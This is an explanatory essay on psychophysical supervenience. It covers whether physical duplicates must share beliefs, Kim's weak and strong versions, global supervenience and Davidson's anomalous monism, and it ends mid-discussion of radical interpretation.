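# Psychophysical supervenience and whether physical duplicates can lack mental states

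## Supervenience, physical duplicates and beliefs

Psychophysical supervenience is the thesis that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. If it is true, two people who are physically exactly alike must also be alike in what they think, want and feel. Philosophers of mind took it up in the 1970s and 1980s, largely because it seemed to let them hold that the physical facts fix the mental ones without identifying beliefs and pains with brain states.

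Suppose someone made a molecule-for-molecule copy of a woman who speaks English. The thesis bears on whether the copy must believe what she believes, and whether it must believe anything at all. These are separate questions, since the copy could have many beliefs without having exactly hers. A belief here is a state of taking something to be true. Its content, for example that it is raining or that there is life on Mars, can be true or false.

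### The slogan and the word

A-properties supervene on B-properties when there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference. In the psychophysical case, the B-properties, or base properties, are physical. Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), give the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. Her copy has the same size, weight and pattern of blues and greens as the original, but it has a different author and would sell for much less at Sotheby's. So the arrangement of colours on a canvas supervenes on its microphysical properties, but its authorship does not. Whether the copy is as beautiful as the original is more controversial. One can ask whether the copied speaker's beliefs are more like the colours or more like the authorship.

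Authorship does supervene on a base that includes more than the canvas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper depend only on where the ink is, but whether the bill is a real dollar depends on who printed it and where, so even a perfect copy can be counterfeit. If beliefs are like that, a defender of supervenience can reply that the base must include the speaker's surroundings and past.

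Supervenience usually holds in only one direction. In another of McLaughlin and Bennett's examples, a washing machine and a paper bag differ greatly in their physical properties but not in their mental properties, because neither has any.

Philosophers of mind took the word "supervenience" from ethics. Lloyd Morgan had written in 1923 of new properties that "supervene" on simpler ones, but he used the word in roughly its dictionary sense, to mean that they appear as something additional and unexpected. G. E. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, expressed the later idea without using the word. He wrote that if a kind of value is intrinsic, two exactly similar things cannot possess it in different degrees. R. M. Hare used the word for the relation between moral and natural properties in 1952, and later recalled that people in Oxford were already using it that way in the 1940s,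 though he did not recall who they were. Donald Davidson (1970), in *Mental Events*, wrote that mental characteristics might depend, or supervene, on physical ones, so that no two events could be "alike in all physical respects but differing in some mental respect". He gave no argument for this in the passage and claimed only that his own position was consistent with it. Jaegwon Kim (1982), in *Psychophysical Supervenience*, asked what reason there might be for accepting it, and began with a physical replica of a living human being.

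### What "cannot" means

The thesis depends heavily on what "cannot" means, and Moore had already distinguished some of its possible meanings. One is that exactly similar things never in fact differ in value. Moore pointed out that this would be true if nothing in the universe happened to have an exact double. Similarly, nobody has ever met an exact physical double of anyone, so "no two physically identical people ever differ mentally" may well be true simply because there are no such pairs. A useful version of the thesis has to cover doubles who never exist.

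Philosophers usually handle this by talking about possible worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* defines a possible world as a way the world could have been, and the way the world actually is counts as one. Something is possible if it holds in at least one possible world and necessary if it holds in all of them. Talking this way does not commit anyone to a view about what possible worlds are.

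Whether one property supervenes on another can depend on which possible worlds one counts. Something is nomologically possible if it is consistent with the actual laws of nature, and metaphysically possible if it is possible in the widest sense, whatever the laws of nature. McLaughlin and Bennett give the example of the Wiedemann-Franz law, which links how well a metal conducts electricity to how well it conducts heat. Given the law, two pieces of metal at the same temperature cannot differ in one kind of conductivity without differing in the other, so each kind supervenes on the other. But if the law could have been different, there is a metaphysically possible world in which two pieces of metal conduct heat equally well and electricity unequally. By contrast, two perfect spheres with the same volume must have the same surface area, whatever the laws of nature.

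Some philosophers, including Sydney Shoemaker, would resist this treatment of conductivity because they think a property could not have played a different role in the laws. On their view, the two kinds of possibility differ much less, if at all.

Moore made a similar distinction using a patch of yellow. He thought that anything exactly like the patch must also be yellow, even in a universe with quite different causal laws. But if everyone who sees the patch enjoys it, that could well be due to causal laws, and under other laws an exactly similar patch might please no one. He admitted that he did not know what this unconditional "must" was, since he could not see how to derive it from logic. Most philosophers would now call it metaphysical necessity, though they still disagree about how we can know what is metaphysically possible.

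This gives two claims about the copied speaker: that the actual laws of nature rule out a physical copy of her without beliefs, and that such a copy would be impossible under any laws. The dispute is over whether a copy would have a mind, and what that mind would be like, not over whether a copy could exist. Kim took the existence of a replica to be consistent with all known laws of nature.

### Four kinds of duplicate

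"A copy" can also mean several things. Suppose the speaker, Ruth, once spent a summer in Vienna and believes there is life on Mars.

- A complete duplicate is physically the same as Ruth in its intrinsic make-up, its surroundings and its causal history. It grew up among people just like her neighbours, under a sky with a planet just like Mars in it, and it spent a summer in a city just like Vienna.
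- An intrinsic duplicate is physically the same from the skin inwards, with surroundings and history left free to differ. A laboratory could have finished it this morning. (Davidson's later "Swampman", a replica that a lightning strike produces by accident, is the best-known case.)
- A functional duplicate has the same internal causal organisation, whatever its material. Its inner states affect one another, and respond to stimuli and produce behaviour, in the pattern that Ruth's do, but its chemistry could be Martian or it could run on circuits.
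- A behavioural duplicate does and would do whatever Ruth does and would do, whatever goes on inside. Ask it whether there is life on Mars and it answers "yes".

As long as the physical laws stay fixed, these kinds of duplicate run from the most demanding to the least. A complete duplicate is also an intrinsic one, and an intrinsic duplicate has the same causal organisation as Ruth, so it would respond as she would to the same stimuli. If someone could show that anything that merely behaves like Ruth must have beliefs, the other cases would therefore need no further argument. And if even a complete duplicate could lack beliefs, sharing Ruth's structure or behaviour could not guarantee them. The ordering fails once the physical laws may vary, because the same arrangement of particles might behave very differently under different laws, or fly apart.

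Davidson used the Mars example to argue that nobody can define belief in terms of behaviour. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he says "yes" when asked. This definition works only if he understands English, makes the sound intentionally and is answering the question. Each correction adds another mental condition, and Davidson thought the corrections would never end. But one family of properties can supervene on another even if nobody can define the first in terms of the second, so his argument does not show that something could match Ruth in all its actual and possible behaviour and have no beliefs.

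### What Kim's replica shares

Kim's replica is an intrinsic duplicate, and Kim thought that most people are strongly inclined to say it would be psychologically indistinguishable from the original, with the same beliefs, memories, likes, dislikes and hopes. He then took some of this back. Kim remembered being strafed by a jet fighter in a war more than twenty years earlier. A replica fresh from the laboratory would have equally vivid images of the attack and would claim to have nightmares about it, but it would not remember the attack, because nothing of the kind ever happened to it. Kim thought the replica could not think of Vienna either. It might picture the church that he used to visit there, but a man from Iowa who has never heard of Vienna could have exactly the same image of a church in his home town, and nobody would say that he was thinking of Vienna.

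So Kim narrowed the thesis to states he called internal, roughly those whose occurrence in a creature implies nothing about other times or other objects. Remembering is not internal, but seeming to remember is. Believing that ghosts are malevolent is also internal, since one can believe it whether or not ghosts exist. On this view, Ruth's laboratory copy would lack her memories of Vienna and some of her knowledge, but would still have many beliefs.

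Kim argues for the narrower thesis as follows. He and his replica have the same physical structure, and therefore the same dispositions to respond to stimuli. They will soon be doing different things, one typing and the other playing tennis, but this does not affect their dispositions. To explain why Kim responds as he does, a psychologist posits internal states that come between stimulus and behaviour. Kim borrows the functionalist view that psychological states just are the states that play this part. Since the replica responds in the same ways, a consistent psychologist must posit the same states in the replica.

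This seems a decent argument that anyone who credits Kim with beliefs should credit the replica with them too. It is less clear whether the argument shows what is metaphysically possible. The step from shared structure to shared dispositions assumes that the same laws of nature apply to both, so the argument doesn't cover a replica governed by different laws. Kim himself called the functionalist step perhaps the most controversial one, and he hesitated to accept functionalism for every psychological state.

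His hesitation was about conscious experience, such as raw feelings and visual images. He said that the argument did not bear on whether these supervene on bodily states, and that it was hard to see what a general argument for their supervenience would look like. Belief seems different, because people identify a belief by its content and by what it leads someone to say and do, whereas they identify a pain by how it feels. Davidson also distinguished beliefs from pains. He took the mark of the mental to be intentionality rather than privacy or subjectivity. Intentionality is the feature by which a thought or a hope is about something, and he allowed that it may seem doubtful whether the feeling of a pain has it.

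A duplicate might therefore lack only experience or only beliefs. One could hold that Ruth's copy would believe there is life on Mars but feel nothing, like a zombie (a being physically identical to a conscious one but without conscious experience). One could also hold that a copy made this morning would feel pain but have no beliefs yet, because nothing in its short past connects its inner states to anything they could be about. An argument about experience does not apply to belief without a further premise linking the two.

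### What supervenience leaves open

Even if psychophysical supervenience is true, it leaves open why mental and physical properties vary together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a list of possibilities from Kim's later work. Physical states might cause mental ones, or be related to them somewhat as parts are to a whole. The connection might follow from the meanings of mental words. God might have arranged it, as Malebranche and Leibniz thought. Or it might be a brute fact that nobody can explain.

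Supervenience can hold even when neither thing depends on the other. The fact that two and two make four cannot vary, so it cannot vary without a difference in whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today. By definition, then, it supervenes on whether she is wearing one. The example comes from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which also quotes Simon Blackburn's 1984 remark that supervenience is usually "quite uninteresting by itself" and that the interesting question is why it holds.

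That is a little harsh, because whether a physical copy could lack beliefs is a question about the pattern itself. But Blackburn has a point, since how far we can trust the pattern depends on what explains it. The two conductivities vary together because of a law, so we have no reason to expect them to where the law does not hold. Being water and being H2O are the same property, so they go together under any laws. Without some idea of which case belief resembles, it is hard to say anything with confidence about a copy of Ruth in a world with different laws.

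For the same reason, accepting supervenience does not make anyone a physicalist. A substance dualist, who thinks that minds are immaterial things, can hold that the laws of nature prevent a mind from changing unless its body does. McLaughlin and Bennett think that almost everyone, including Cartesian dualists, accepts some version of the thesis. Dualists and physicalists disagree about how strong a version is true. They could agree that the laboratory's copy of Ruth has beliefs, but disagree about whether a copy would have any in a world with the same physics but different laws connecting bodies with minds.

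## Weak, strong and global supervenience

The slogan "no mental difference without a physical difference" leaves open whether the two things being compared must be in the same possible world. In 1984 Jaegwon Kim distinguished weak supervenience, which compares things only within a world, from strong supervenience, which also compares things in different worlds. Davidson later said that he had meant only the weak version. The choice matters for Ruth's copy because weak supervenience allows some physical duplicates to lack beliefs.

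### Two ways to state each version

Kim's definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, use possible worlds. For mental and physical properties they come to this:

- Weak supervenience: for any possible world w, and any x and y in w, if x and y are physically exactly alike, then they are mentally exactly alike.
- Strong supervenience: for any possible worlds w1 and w2, and any x in w1 and y in w2, if x in w1 is physically exactly like y in w2, then x in w1 is mentally exactly like y in w2.

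Strong supervenience entails weak supervenience because w1 and w2 may be the same world. In *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, Mark Moyer (2008) describes the difference in terms of functions, here rules that determine a thing's mental properties from its physical ones. Strong supervenience requires a single rule that works in every possible world, whereas weak supervenience requires only that each world have a rule, which may differ from one world to the next.

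Kim also stated both versions with the word "necessarily". Write □ for "necessarily", and let M stand for any mental property and P for any physical one:

- Weak: □∀x∀M(Mx → ∃P(Px & ∀y(Py → My)))
- Strong: □∀x∀M(Mx → ∃P(Px & □∀y(Py → My)))

Weak supervenience says that, necessarily, if anything has a mental property M, then it has some physical property P such that everything with P has M. Strong supervenience adds a second "necessarily" before "everything with P has M". The first "necessarily", the outer □, applies the claim to every possible world. Without the second, the inner □, "everything with P" covers only the things in the world under consideration. With it, the phrase covers things in all possible worlds, so if Ruth has a belief, she has some physical property P that nothing in any possible world could have without also having that belief.

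Kim at first thought that the two ways of stating each version were equivalent, but they aren't quite. The formulas require anything with a mental property to have a physical property too, whereas the definitions in terms of worlds allow a mind with no physical properties, provided that everything else without physical properties is mentally just like it. The formulas also require a single physical property to guarantee each mental one. Suppose the base contains just two properties, P and Q, and the supervening property is having both. Two things that are alike in P and in Q cannot differ in whether they have both, so the definitions in terms of worlds are satisfied. But neither P alone nor Q alone guarantees having both, so the formulas are false. The formulas and the definitions become equivalent if we count combinations and negations of physical properties as further physical properties,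 although some philosophers doubt that we may. The difference matters little for duplicates of Ruth, since they share every physical property in the base.

### A model with two worlds

Suppose there are only two possible worlds. Let P1 be a complete physical state, covering every property in the base. In world 1, Ann and Ben are both in P1 and believe that it is raining. In world 2, Cal is in P1 but does not believe that it is raining.

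Weak supervenience holds in this model because Ann and Ben, the only people who share both a world and a physical state, are mentally alike. Cal has no physical duplicate in his world. The weak formula also holds. In world 1 everyone in P1 has the belief, and in world 2 the formula requires nothing because nobody has the belief.

Strong supervenience fails because Ann and Cal are physically alike but only Ann has the belief. The formula requires anything in world 2 with P1 to have the belief too, and this is not the case.

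If we add world 3, in which Dee and Eve are both in P1 but only Dee believes that it is raining, weak supervenience fails too, because two people in the same world are physically alike but differ in belief. Dee and Eve are also a counterexample to strong supervenience, and would be even if world 3 were the only world.

World 2 could also contain billions of people, each physically just like someone in our world, and none of them with a single belief. Weak supervenience permits this as long as nobody else in World 2 is physically identical to one of them and does have beliefs. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds weak supervenience too weak for physicalism. If you could have had different thoughts without any physical difference in you, your thoughts don't seem to depend only on your physical state.

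Weak supervenience also has an odd consequence when we ask what would have happened had someone copied Ruth. Nobody has, so the question is about another possible world. Weak supervenience requires the copy to match Ruth as she is in that world, but it doesn't require Ruth to have any beliefs there, even if she is physically just as she is here. It would be absurd for her to lose all her beliefs because a laboratory had copied her. In judging this absurd, we assume that the link between bodies and minds would have stayed the same, and weak supervenience doesn't supply that assumption.

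### Which worlds count

One choice is whether to compare things across worlds. Another is whether "any possible world" includes only the nomologically possible worlds, where the actual laws of nature hold, or all the metaphysically possible ones. People sometimes confuse the two choices, perhaps because both can make a supervenience thesis "stronger", but together they give four different theses. In the table, Ruth has beliefs, and a duplicate of Ruth is anything that shares all her base properties.

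| Version | Worlds that count | Duplicates without beliefs that it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nomologically possible | Under the actual laws, only in worlds where nothing in Ruth's physical state has beliefs. Under other laws, in any world. |
| Weak | Metaphysically possible | Under any laws, but only in worlds where nothing in Ruth's physical state has beliefs. |
| Strong | Nomologically possible | None under the actual laws. Under other laws, in any world. |
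| Strong | Metaphysically possible | None. |

All four rule out a duplicate of Ruth who lives in the actual world and has no beliefs. They differ only over duplicates in merely possible worlds.

The names are a little misleading, because strong supervenience entails weak only when the strong thesis covers every world that the weak one covers. For example, strong supervenience across the nomologically possible worlds neither entails nor is entailed by weak supervenience across all metaphysically possible worlds. The strong thesis allows a world with different laws to contain two physical duplicates who differ mentally, which the weak thesis forbids. Conversely, the weak thesis permits a world with our laws in which physical duplicates of us exist but nobody has beliefs, and the strong thesis rules that out.

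Dualists who attribute the link between minds and bodies to contingent laws will usually accept strong supervenience across nomologically possible worlds, but reject both weak and strong supervenience across metaphysically possible ones. Physicalists generally want something closer to strong supervenience across all metaphysically possible worlds. It is harder to see who would want weak supervenience in every metaphysically possible world but strong supervenience only across some narrower range. That combination allows a world where everything with P1 has the belief and another where nothing with P1 has it, but no world where only some things with P1 have it.

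### Blackburn's puzzle about mixed worlds

Simon Blackburn thought that this pattern needed explaining. He was writing about morality, and he built the pattern into his definition of supervenience. As Wright (1985), in his review of *Spreading the Word*, sets it out, a property M supervenes on a property P, in Blackburn's sense, when two things are true:

- It is not necessary that everything with P has M.
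- It is necessary that if anything has both P and M, then everything with P has M.

Blackburn thought that no complete description of an action in non-moral terms entails that the action is wrong. But anyone who calls one action wrong has to call every other action of exactly that description wrong too. If wrongness were a quality in its own right, we might expect one action to have it and an exact match to lack it. Blackburn later called what rules this out the "ban on mixed worlds".

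The same puzzle arises for belief. If P1 can occur with the belief that it is raining, as in world 1, and without it, as in world 2, why can't both cases occur in one world? World 3, where they do, looks no stranger than the other two.

Blackburn explained the ban in the moral case by appeal to projectivism, the view that moral judgements express our attitudes and do not describe moral facts. On this view the ban is a rule for people who make moral judgements, and a system of valuing things without it would not serve the purposes for which we moralise. Wright objected that if anything is a projection of our responses, finding things funny is, and we have no duty to be consistent about that. Someone can laugh at a joke on Monday and be bored by it on Tuesday. So the projectivist also has to explain why moral responses come with the rule, and a projectivist about belief would have to do the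 same for belief. Even if that explanation worked, it would only give us a rule about ascribing beliefs to Ruth and her copy. It would not show that the copy must have them.

Sometimes the pattern can be explained. McLaughlin and Bennett's encyclopedia entry gives the case of two people who have asserted exactly the same propositions. Within a world, either both have asserted something true or neither has, because a proposition has only one truth value in a given world. But in another world, where the facts are different, someone might assert the same propositions and be wrong every time. So having asserted a truth supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on which propositions someone has asserted. We can explain the ban here because the facts that make the propositions true or false stay constant within a world and vary between worlds.

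The laws of nature look like a promising way to do this for belief. Perhaps world 1 has a law that links P1 to the belief and world 2 does not. This explains both worlds but, as Moyer points out, not the ban. If such laws are contingent, there is also a world without any, where minds vary independently of bodies and nothing prevents a Dee and an Eve. We could exclude that world by counting only worlds with our laws. But if belief depends only on P1 and the laws, then P1 goes with the belief in every world that counts. This explains strong supervenience across the nomologically possible worlds, which never raised this puzzle.

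Functionalism offers a somewhat better explanation. On this view, having a belief is being in some state with the right causes and effects. P1 might have those causes and effects under the laws of world 1 but lack them under the laws of world 2. Within either world the laws are the same for everyone, so two people in P1 could not differ in whether they have the belief. Moyer rejects this explanation as well, because functionalists don't require the state to be physical. In some metaphysically possible world, Dee and Eve are both in P1, which lacks the right effects there, but Dee also has a state made of ectoplasm that has them. Dee therefore has the belief and Eve does not.

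This seems right as an objection to weak supervenience across all metaphysically possible worlds. It wouldn't apply if we counted only worlds that contain nothing non-physical but let their physical laws vary. Among those worlds, functionalism seems to produce the pattern Blackburn found puzzling, and to explain it. Ruth's duplicate could lack beliefs under strange enough physical laws, but never in the same world as a duplicate who had them.

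One could also treat the ban on mixtures as brute, meaning that nothing more basic explains it. Nick Zangwill (1997), in *Explaining Supervenience*, argues that some supervenience relations, including moral and mental ones, are brute. He may be right, but a brute ban seems harder to accept than a brute link between P1 and belief. Moyer doubts that we could have any reason to think that a brute connection takes one particular form, such as the weak one.

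Another reply is to deny that P1 can occur without the belief, and to explain why this seemed possible. Noonan (2020), in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, thinks Blackburn's best formulation was his original one, which concerned concepts. No natural description of an action conceptually entails a moral one, but it is a conceptual truth that the moral supervenes on the natural. Noonan argues that a realist can explain this by treating the names of moral properties as descriptive names of natural properties. If "wrongness" picks out some natural property by description, we can know that actions with exactly the same natural properties are equally wrong, even if we can't work out from the concepts which natural property wrongness is.

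If belief words worked in a similar way, someone who understood them could consistently imagine P1 without the belief, even though this would be metaphysically impossible. World 2 would then not exist, so there would be no mixed worlds to rule out.

### Moyer's argument from recombination

Moyer argues that the puzzle shows something stronger, that for intrinsic properties (those a thing has regardless of what is going on outside it), weak supervenience across metaphysically possible worlds is equivalent to strong supervenience. He relies on a recombination principle, which says that for any two individuals in different worlds, there is a third world that contains exact matches of both. An exact match shares all of a thing's intrinsic properties, including mental ones if those are intrinsic, so it is more than a physical duplicate. David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong accepted similar principles,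 roughly that any two separate things could exist together.

Suppose that P1 and the belief that it is raining are both intrinsic. Then the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose strong supervenience fails. Ann, in world 1, is in P1 and has the belief. Cal, in world 2, is in P1 and lacks it.
2. By the recombination principle, there is a world that contains an exact match of Ann and an exact match of Cal.
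3. Since P1 is intrinsic, both matches are in P1.
4. Since the belief is intrinsic, Ann's match has it and Cal's match lacks it.
5. So two people in one world are physically alike and differ in belief, and weak supervenience fails.

Whenever strong supervenience fails, then, weak supervenience fails too. Kim used a pair of worlds much like worlds 1 and 2 to argue that the two versions differ. Moyer concludes that this argument rested on a partial description of what is possible, because if those two worlds are possible, so is world 3. Anyone who accepts Moyer's argument and thinks that a duplicate of Ruth could lack beliefs in some distant possible world must also accept that there is a possible world where the duplicate lives alongside a physically identical person who has them.

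Moyer acknowledges that the argument concerns only metaphysical possibility. Ann's world and Cal's world might each obey the actual laws while a world that combined them did not, so the argument doesn't show that the two nomological theses are equivalent. Moyer also secures the recombination principle partly by definition. Someone might object that a particle's charge is intrinsic yet requires a certain electric field around it, so charged particles cannot be recombined freely. Moyer replies by counting a property as intrinsic only if it is independent of the intrinsic properties of separate things. He admits that this shifts the argument to whether the properties we care about are intrinsic in that sense.

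If belief is not intrinsic, step 4 fails. Ann's match shares her intrinsic properties but need not share her surroundings or her past, so we can't infer that it believes what she believes. Moyer gives being the tallest person in the world as an example of a property for which the step fails. A man who is 7 feet 11 inches tall might be the tallest in one world, while a man of the same height in another world is not. But within any one world, if one person of that height is the tallest or equal tallest, so is everyone else of that height. Being the tallest therefore supervenes weakly but not strongly on height. Copying the two men into a single world doesn't produce a counterexample to weak supervenience, because a copy of the tallest man need not be the tallest in the new world.

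However, the argument may still apply to belief, because Moyer extends it to what he calls local properties, which depend only on what some region of space and time around the thing is like. Having a brother is a local property. It is not intrinsic, but we can copy it by copying a region large enough to include the parents' lives and any sons they had. If Ann's belief depends on her surroundings and history, we can try copying those along with her. Suppose that her region and Cal's are physically alike but only Ann has the belief. A world that contains copies of both regions will then contain a believer and a non-believer who are physically alike, as are their surroundings and histories, so weak supervenience fails on this wider base too.

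Being the tallest resists this treatment because it depends on whether anyone in the whole world is taller. Moyer doubts that beliefs are like that. If a twelve-foot person appeared in a distant corner of the universe, the tallest man on Earth would no longer be the tallest person, but nobody would stop believing that two plus two is four. This is plausible for most distant events but less clearly right for laws of nature, which may also be facts about a whole world and may not be preserved when we copy a region. Moyer concedes that having a mind might depend on the laws, but he gives the same reply as for ectoplasm, that if the laws matter, non-physical things they govern could matter too, and then belief doesn't supervene on the physical in every world. His case against accepting weak supervenience without strong is therefore most secure if the thesis covers all metaphysically possible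 worlds, and least secure if it covers only physical worlds with varying laws.

### Comparing whole worlds

Suppose that nobody can believe there is life on Mars in a world that has never contained Mars. Ruth, who lives in a world with Mars, believes there is life on it. Her duplicate in a world without Mars is physically identical to her from the skin inwards but lacks that belief. Strong supervenience then fails if the base includes only intrinsic physical properties. One remedy is to add surroundings and history to the base. Another is to compare entire worlds instead of individuals. Global supervenience holds when any worlds with the same overall pattern of base properties also have the same overall pattern of supervening properties. The worlds with and without Mars differ physically, so the difference in belief between Ruth and her duplicate is consistent with global supervenience.

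It takes some care to say what it is for two worlds to have the same pattern. Leuenberger (2009), in *What Is Global Supervenience?*, imagines one world that contains only a red cube and a blue sphere, and another that contains only a blue cube and a red sphere. If we pair cube with cube and sphere with sphere, the worlds match in shape and differ in colour. If we pair red with red and blue with blue, they match in colour and differ in shape. So philosophers define global supervenience in terms of pairings that match everything in one world with exactly one thing in the other. A pairing preserves a property if, whenever it matches two things, both have the property or neither does. There are three forms:

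- Weak global supervenience: for any two worlds, if some pairing preserves all the base properties, then some pairing, possibly a different one, preserves all the supervening properties.
- Intermediate global supervenience: for any two worlds, if some pairing preserves all the base properties, then at least one pairing preserves both the base properties and the supervening ones.
- Strong global supervenience: for any two worlds, every pairing that preserves all the base properties also preserves all the supervening ones.

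Suppose that in one world Ruth believes there is life on Mars and her neighbour Sam, who is physically quite different, does not. A second world is physically identical, but there Sam's counterpart has the belief and Ruth's lacks it. Weak global supervenience permits this because pairing each person with their own counterpart preserves the physical properties, while pairing Ruth with Sam's counterpart and Sam with Ruth's preserves who has the belief. For a single property like this belief, the weak form in effect fixes only how many things have it, and those things need not be people. Ruth's complete physical duplicate could lack the belief if something else, such as a tea towel, had it instead.

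The intermediate form rules this out, because no single pairing preserves both the physical properties and the belief. But suppose that both worlds are symmetrical, so that Sam is physically identical to Ruth and everything on her side of the world has an exact match on his. In each world, only one of them has the belief. We can then pair the believer in one world with the believer in the other, and this preserves the physical properties too, since Sam and Ruth are physically alike. So the intermediate form allows physically identical people to swap mental states.

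Strong global supervenience forbids the swap, because pairing Ruth with her own counterpart, who lacks the belief, also preserves the physical properties but pairs a believer with a non-believer. We don't need the second world to show this, since we can pair the first world with itself and exchange Ruth and Sam. But where there is no such symmetry, only one pairing preserves all the physical properties and relations, and the intermediate and strong forms agree. If our universe has no exact mirror of Ruth and everything around her, both forms require her complete duplicate in any physically identical universe to believe what she does.

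Philosophers disagree about which form best captures the idea. Leuenberger finds a fault in each. The intermediate form, for example, is not transitive, so even if beliefs supervene on brains and brains supervene on microphysics, it doesn't follow that beliefs supervene on microphysics. He objects that the strong form can fail for irrelevant reasons. Suppose the numbers seven and nine exist and have no fundamental properties. Exchanging them then preserves every fundamental property, but seven is prime and nine is not, so being prime doesn't supervene on the fundamental properties. This seems harmless for belief, since numbers have no beliefs. Shagrir (2013) concludes in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited* that strong global supervenience is the most useful notion of supervenience we have.

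Kim raised an objection to all three forms of global supervenience. A world could be exactly like ours except for one extra ammonia molecule in a ring of Saturn. Because the two worlds differ physically, global supervenience allows them to differ mentally in any way, even if that world contains no minds at all. Strong supervenience of individuals handles this case better because it compares individuals rather than whole worlds, and a person and her counterpart can be physically alike even though their worlds are not.

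That holds only if the base leaves out the extra molecule. If the base includes every physical fact about Ruth's surroundings, including the total physical description of her world, the molecule makes her differ from her counterpart, and strong supervenience no longer requires them to think alike. It then amounts to global supervenience. Even a base of intrinsic properties includes too much, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, since an extra electron in a toenail would make two people physically different and so permit any mental difference between them.

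Terence Horgan's regional supervenience avoids some of these problems by comparing regions of space and time. We can leave the toenail out of the region, and we can make the region large enough to include any surroundings that a mental state depends on. If Ruth's belief about life on Mars depends on Mars, the region must extend at least as far as the planet and back to when she first heard of it.

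## Davidson's argument against strict psychophysical laws

Donald Davidson denied that any strict law connects physical states with mental states, though such a law might seem to follow if a complete duplicate of Ruth has to share her beliefs. A strict law has no exceptions and needs no "other things being equal" clause. Davidson argued for this in *Mental Events*, where he also suggested that the mental supervenes on the physical. Kim later objected that the two claims conflict.

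Davidson used the absence of these laws to argue that mental events are physical events. He called the resulting view anomalous monism. It is monist because it includes only one basic kind of event, and anomalous (roughly, "lawless") because no strict law mentions beliefs, desires or decisions.

### From three principles to monism

Davidson started from three principles:

- Causal interaction: at least some mental events cause physical events or have physical causes. Rain causes Ruth to believe that it is raining, and her decision to scratch her head causes her arm to rise.
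- The nomological character of causality: if one event causes another, some strict law covers them.
- The anomalism of the mental: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The three principles look inconsistent. If Ruth's decision makes her arm rise, the second principle requires a strict law, and we would expect that law to link decisions of this kind with movements of that kind. But the third principle rules out such a law.

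Davidson's solution depends on the difference between an event and the ways we describe it. Suppose an explosion destroys a bridge and is the most newsworthy event of the day. Then the most newsworthy event of the day destroyed the bridge, but its newsworthiness doesn't explain why the bridge fell, and no law of nature would mention newsworthiness. Davidson thought that one event causes another however we describe them, but that a law applies to events only under certain descriptions.

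Call Ruth's decision m and the rising of her arm p. The argument then goes like this:

1. m causes p (causal interaction).
2. So some strict law covers m and p (the nomological character of causality).
3. No strict law covers m under a mental description (the anomalism of the mental).
4. So m also has a non-mental description, and the strict law covers it under that description (from 2 and 3).
5. Only physics has strict laws (a further assumption).
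6. So m has a physical description (from 4 and 5).
7. Any event with a physical description is a physical event (Davidson's definition).
8. So m is a physical event.

The same reasoning applies to every mental event that has a physical cause or effect, and Davidson believed that they all do.

The conclusion is about individual events, not kinds of events. Ruth's decision to scratch her head might be one kind of neural event on Monday and another kind on Tuesday. Earlier philosophers who identified mental events with physical ones had mostly expected to need evidence of laws connecting the two kinds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out, Davidson's argument needs no such evidence and depends on there being no such laws. The argument covers only states with content, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. It doesn't cover pains and tickles because the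 case for the third principle relies on rational relations between contents.

The most common objection is that anomalous monism makes mental properties causally irrelevant. Ted Honderich gave the example of some pears on a grocer's scale. They are green and French, but neither fact makes the scale read one pound. If strict laws involve only physical properties, the fact that m was Ruth's decision to scratch her head may have as little to do with her arm rising. Davidson replied that one event causes another, and that it makes no sense to add "in virtue of" some property. Many philosophers find this implausible, since it seems sensible to ask which property of the pears moved the scale. However, the objection concerns what mental properties do, and the third principle could be true even if Davidson had no good answer to the objection.

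### Why only some generalisations can become strict

A strict law must take account of everything that could prevent the effect. It can still be probabilistic. If it gives an event a certain chance of happening and the event doesn't happen, no further condition would explain why not. Julie Yoo, in her handbook entry *Anomalous Monism*, adds that having no exceptions is not enough to make a law strict. "All men are mortal" has none, but it isn't strict in Davidson's sense because it doesn't belong to a closed and comprehensive theory. A theory is closed if nothing outside its subject matter causes the events it deals with, and comprehensive if its laws cover all of those events.

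Most of the generalisations we rely on are much rougher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example "Whenever it rains, the grass gets wet". This fails if someone has pitched a tent on the lawn, and meteorology doesn't cover tents. "Dropped objects fall at the same rate" also fails, for feathers, but we can correct this one by mentioning air resistance, which is part of physics just as falling is.

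Davidson called a generalisation homonomic if we can sharpen it in its own vocabulary, and heteronomic if we have to change to a different vocabulary. To make a generalisation strict, we have to include every condition that could produce an exception. If its own vocabulary has terms for all of them, we can in principle make it strict. If not, the strict law, if there is one, will use other terms, and the original generalisation is at best a sign that such a law exists.

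One psychological generalisation is that anyone who believes p, and believes that p entails q, also believes q. It fails when people are tired or distracted, and it can fail because of a blow to the head, which psychology has no terms of its own to describe. So the first principle already rules out strict laws in purely psychological terms, because physical events can always interfere with mental ones.

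It doesn't rule out strict laws in mixed terms. There could be a law that anyone who has these two beliefs, and whose brain is in physical condition P, also believes q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Homonomic and Heteronomic Generalizations* objects that Davidson's distinction leaves out such laws because it assumes that a finished law uses a single vocabulary. This objection seems right, and it matters because a psychophysical law is a law in mixed vocabulary. Davidson needs an independent reason why mental and physical terms can't appear together in a strict law, and he looked for one in the way we work out what people believe.

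### Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

Imagine an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. She has no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what he believes, and has to work out both his language and his beliefs from what he says and does in various circumstances. Davidson called this radical interpretation. (David Lewis used the same name for a version that starts from all the physical facts about a person.)

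Suppose the speaker stands in bright sunshine and utters a sentence that the interpreter had taken to mean "It is raining". He may have a false belief about the weather, or the sentence may mean something else. What he says depends on both his beliefs and the meanings of his words, and she can't observe either directly. If she were willing to attribute any amount of error to him, she could assign almost any meaning to his words and then adjust his beliefs and desires to fit. A huge number of interpretations would fit his behaviour, and she would have no reason to choose one over another.

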